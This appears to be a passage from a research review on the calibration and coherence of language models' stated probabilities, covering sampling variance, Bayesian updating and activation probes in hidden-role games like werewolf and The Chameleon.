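A model can give different probabilities for the same case because it samples its words at random. To find out where the variation arises, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest arose after the reasoning was complete.

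This affects any Brier score based on one answer per case. If a model's answers to a case have mean m and variance v, the expected squared error of a single answer is

(m − y)² + v

where y is the outcome. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 0.15. Sampling then adds 0.0225 to the Brier score, almost a tenth of the 0.234 that an uninformed villager scores at the start of Gao and colleagues' nine-player games. Averaging five answers that follow the same reasoning would reduce the added error only to 0.0135, because they share whatever that reasoning got wrong. Averaging five answers with fresh reasoning would reduce it to 0.0045.

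If an evaluator scores only one answer per case, two models with similar scores may change places when the evaluator samples them again.

This variation also complicates comparisons between stated probabilities and decisions. When Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions from probabilities, or the reverse, the predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, if both followed the same piece of reasoning. Yamin and colleagues collected probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. If a model's estimate for a patient varies between conversations, the decision provides a second noisy reading of the same patient, so it can help predict the illness even if the model was perfectly coherent within each conversation.

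Some failures of sufficiency may therefore reflect sampling noise rather than information missing from the model's report. After inferring a belief from all 16 answers, Smolin and Wilder found little additional information in the decisions of highly capable models, which fits this explanation. But this isn't an independent check, because the 16 answers included those decisions.

### Updating on new evidence

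In a hidden-role game, the belief behind an action also has to change as players speak, following Bayes' rule. Suppose a villager thinks Jamie has a 1/3 probability of being a werewolf (odds of 1 to 2) and considers a certain remark twice as likely from a werewolf as from anyone else. If Jamie makes the remark, the odds double to 1 to 1, so the new probability should be 1/2.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they combine their own beliefs with new evidence. Models made nearly Bayesian updates with some methods of incorporating the evidence, but with others they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

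This is possible because Bayes' rule can give an inaccurate probability when its inputs are inaccurate. If werewolves are actually four times as likely to make the remark, the correct probability is 2/3. A model that updates to 0.65 is inconsistent with its own estimate of the evidence, but it is closer to the truth than a model that applies Bayes' rule to that estimate and gets 0.5. Whether a model updates or bets coherently therefore does not prove whether it is well calibrated.

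Other studies disagree about how coherent the updates are. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families before any chat training and found that larger, more capable ones were more coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models were inaccurate without reasoning, even on a problem with a simple exact answer. Beliefs collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possibilities must add up to 1, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. An evaluator who questions a player in a fresh conversation after each message may therefore find more incoherence than one who asks all the questions in one conversation.

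### Better estimates inside the model

Evidence from models' activations suggests that a model can contain a better estimate than the probability it states. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but the output of Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got questions right.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in games with hidden information. In one of these games, The Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows a secret word, and the players give one-word clues before voting on who the chameleon is. Sobotka et al. trained linear probes to read hidden facts from the activations of three open models just before the models acted, and separately asked the models for the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five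 comparisons, including the one for the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder method of reading the activations.

A probe is trained on examples labelled with the right answers, so it may do some of the inference itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt. Those predictors stayed near chance for two of the hidden facts in a matrix game, the opponent's type and the equilibrium strategy, so the models themselves must have done much of the inference for those facts. But the comparisons measured accuracy, and an accurate probe may still be poorly calibrated.

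Models also don't necessarily act on the beliefs that a probe can decode from their activations. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a particular belief, the models' actions changed only weakly. Writing the belief into the prompt had a stronger effect, but it didn't consistently earn the models more points. They estimated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95 percent of games.
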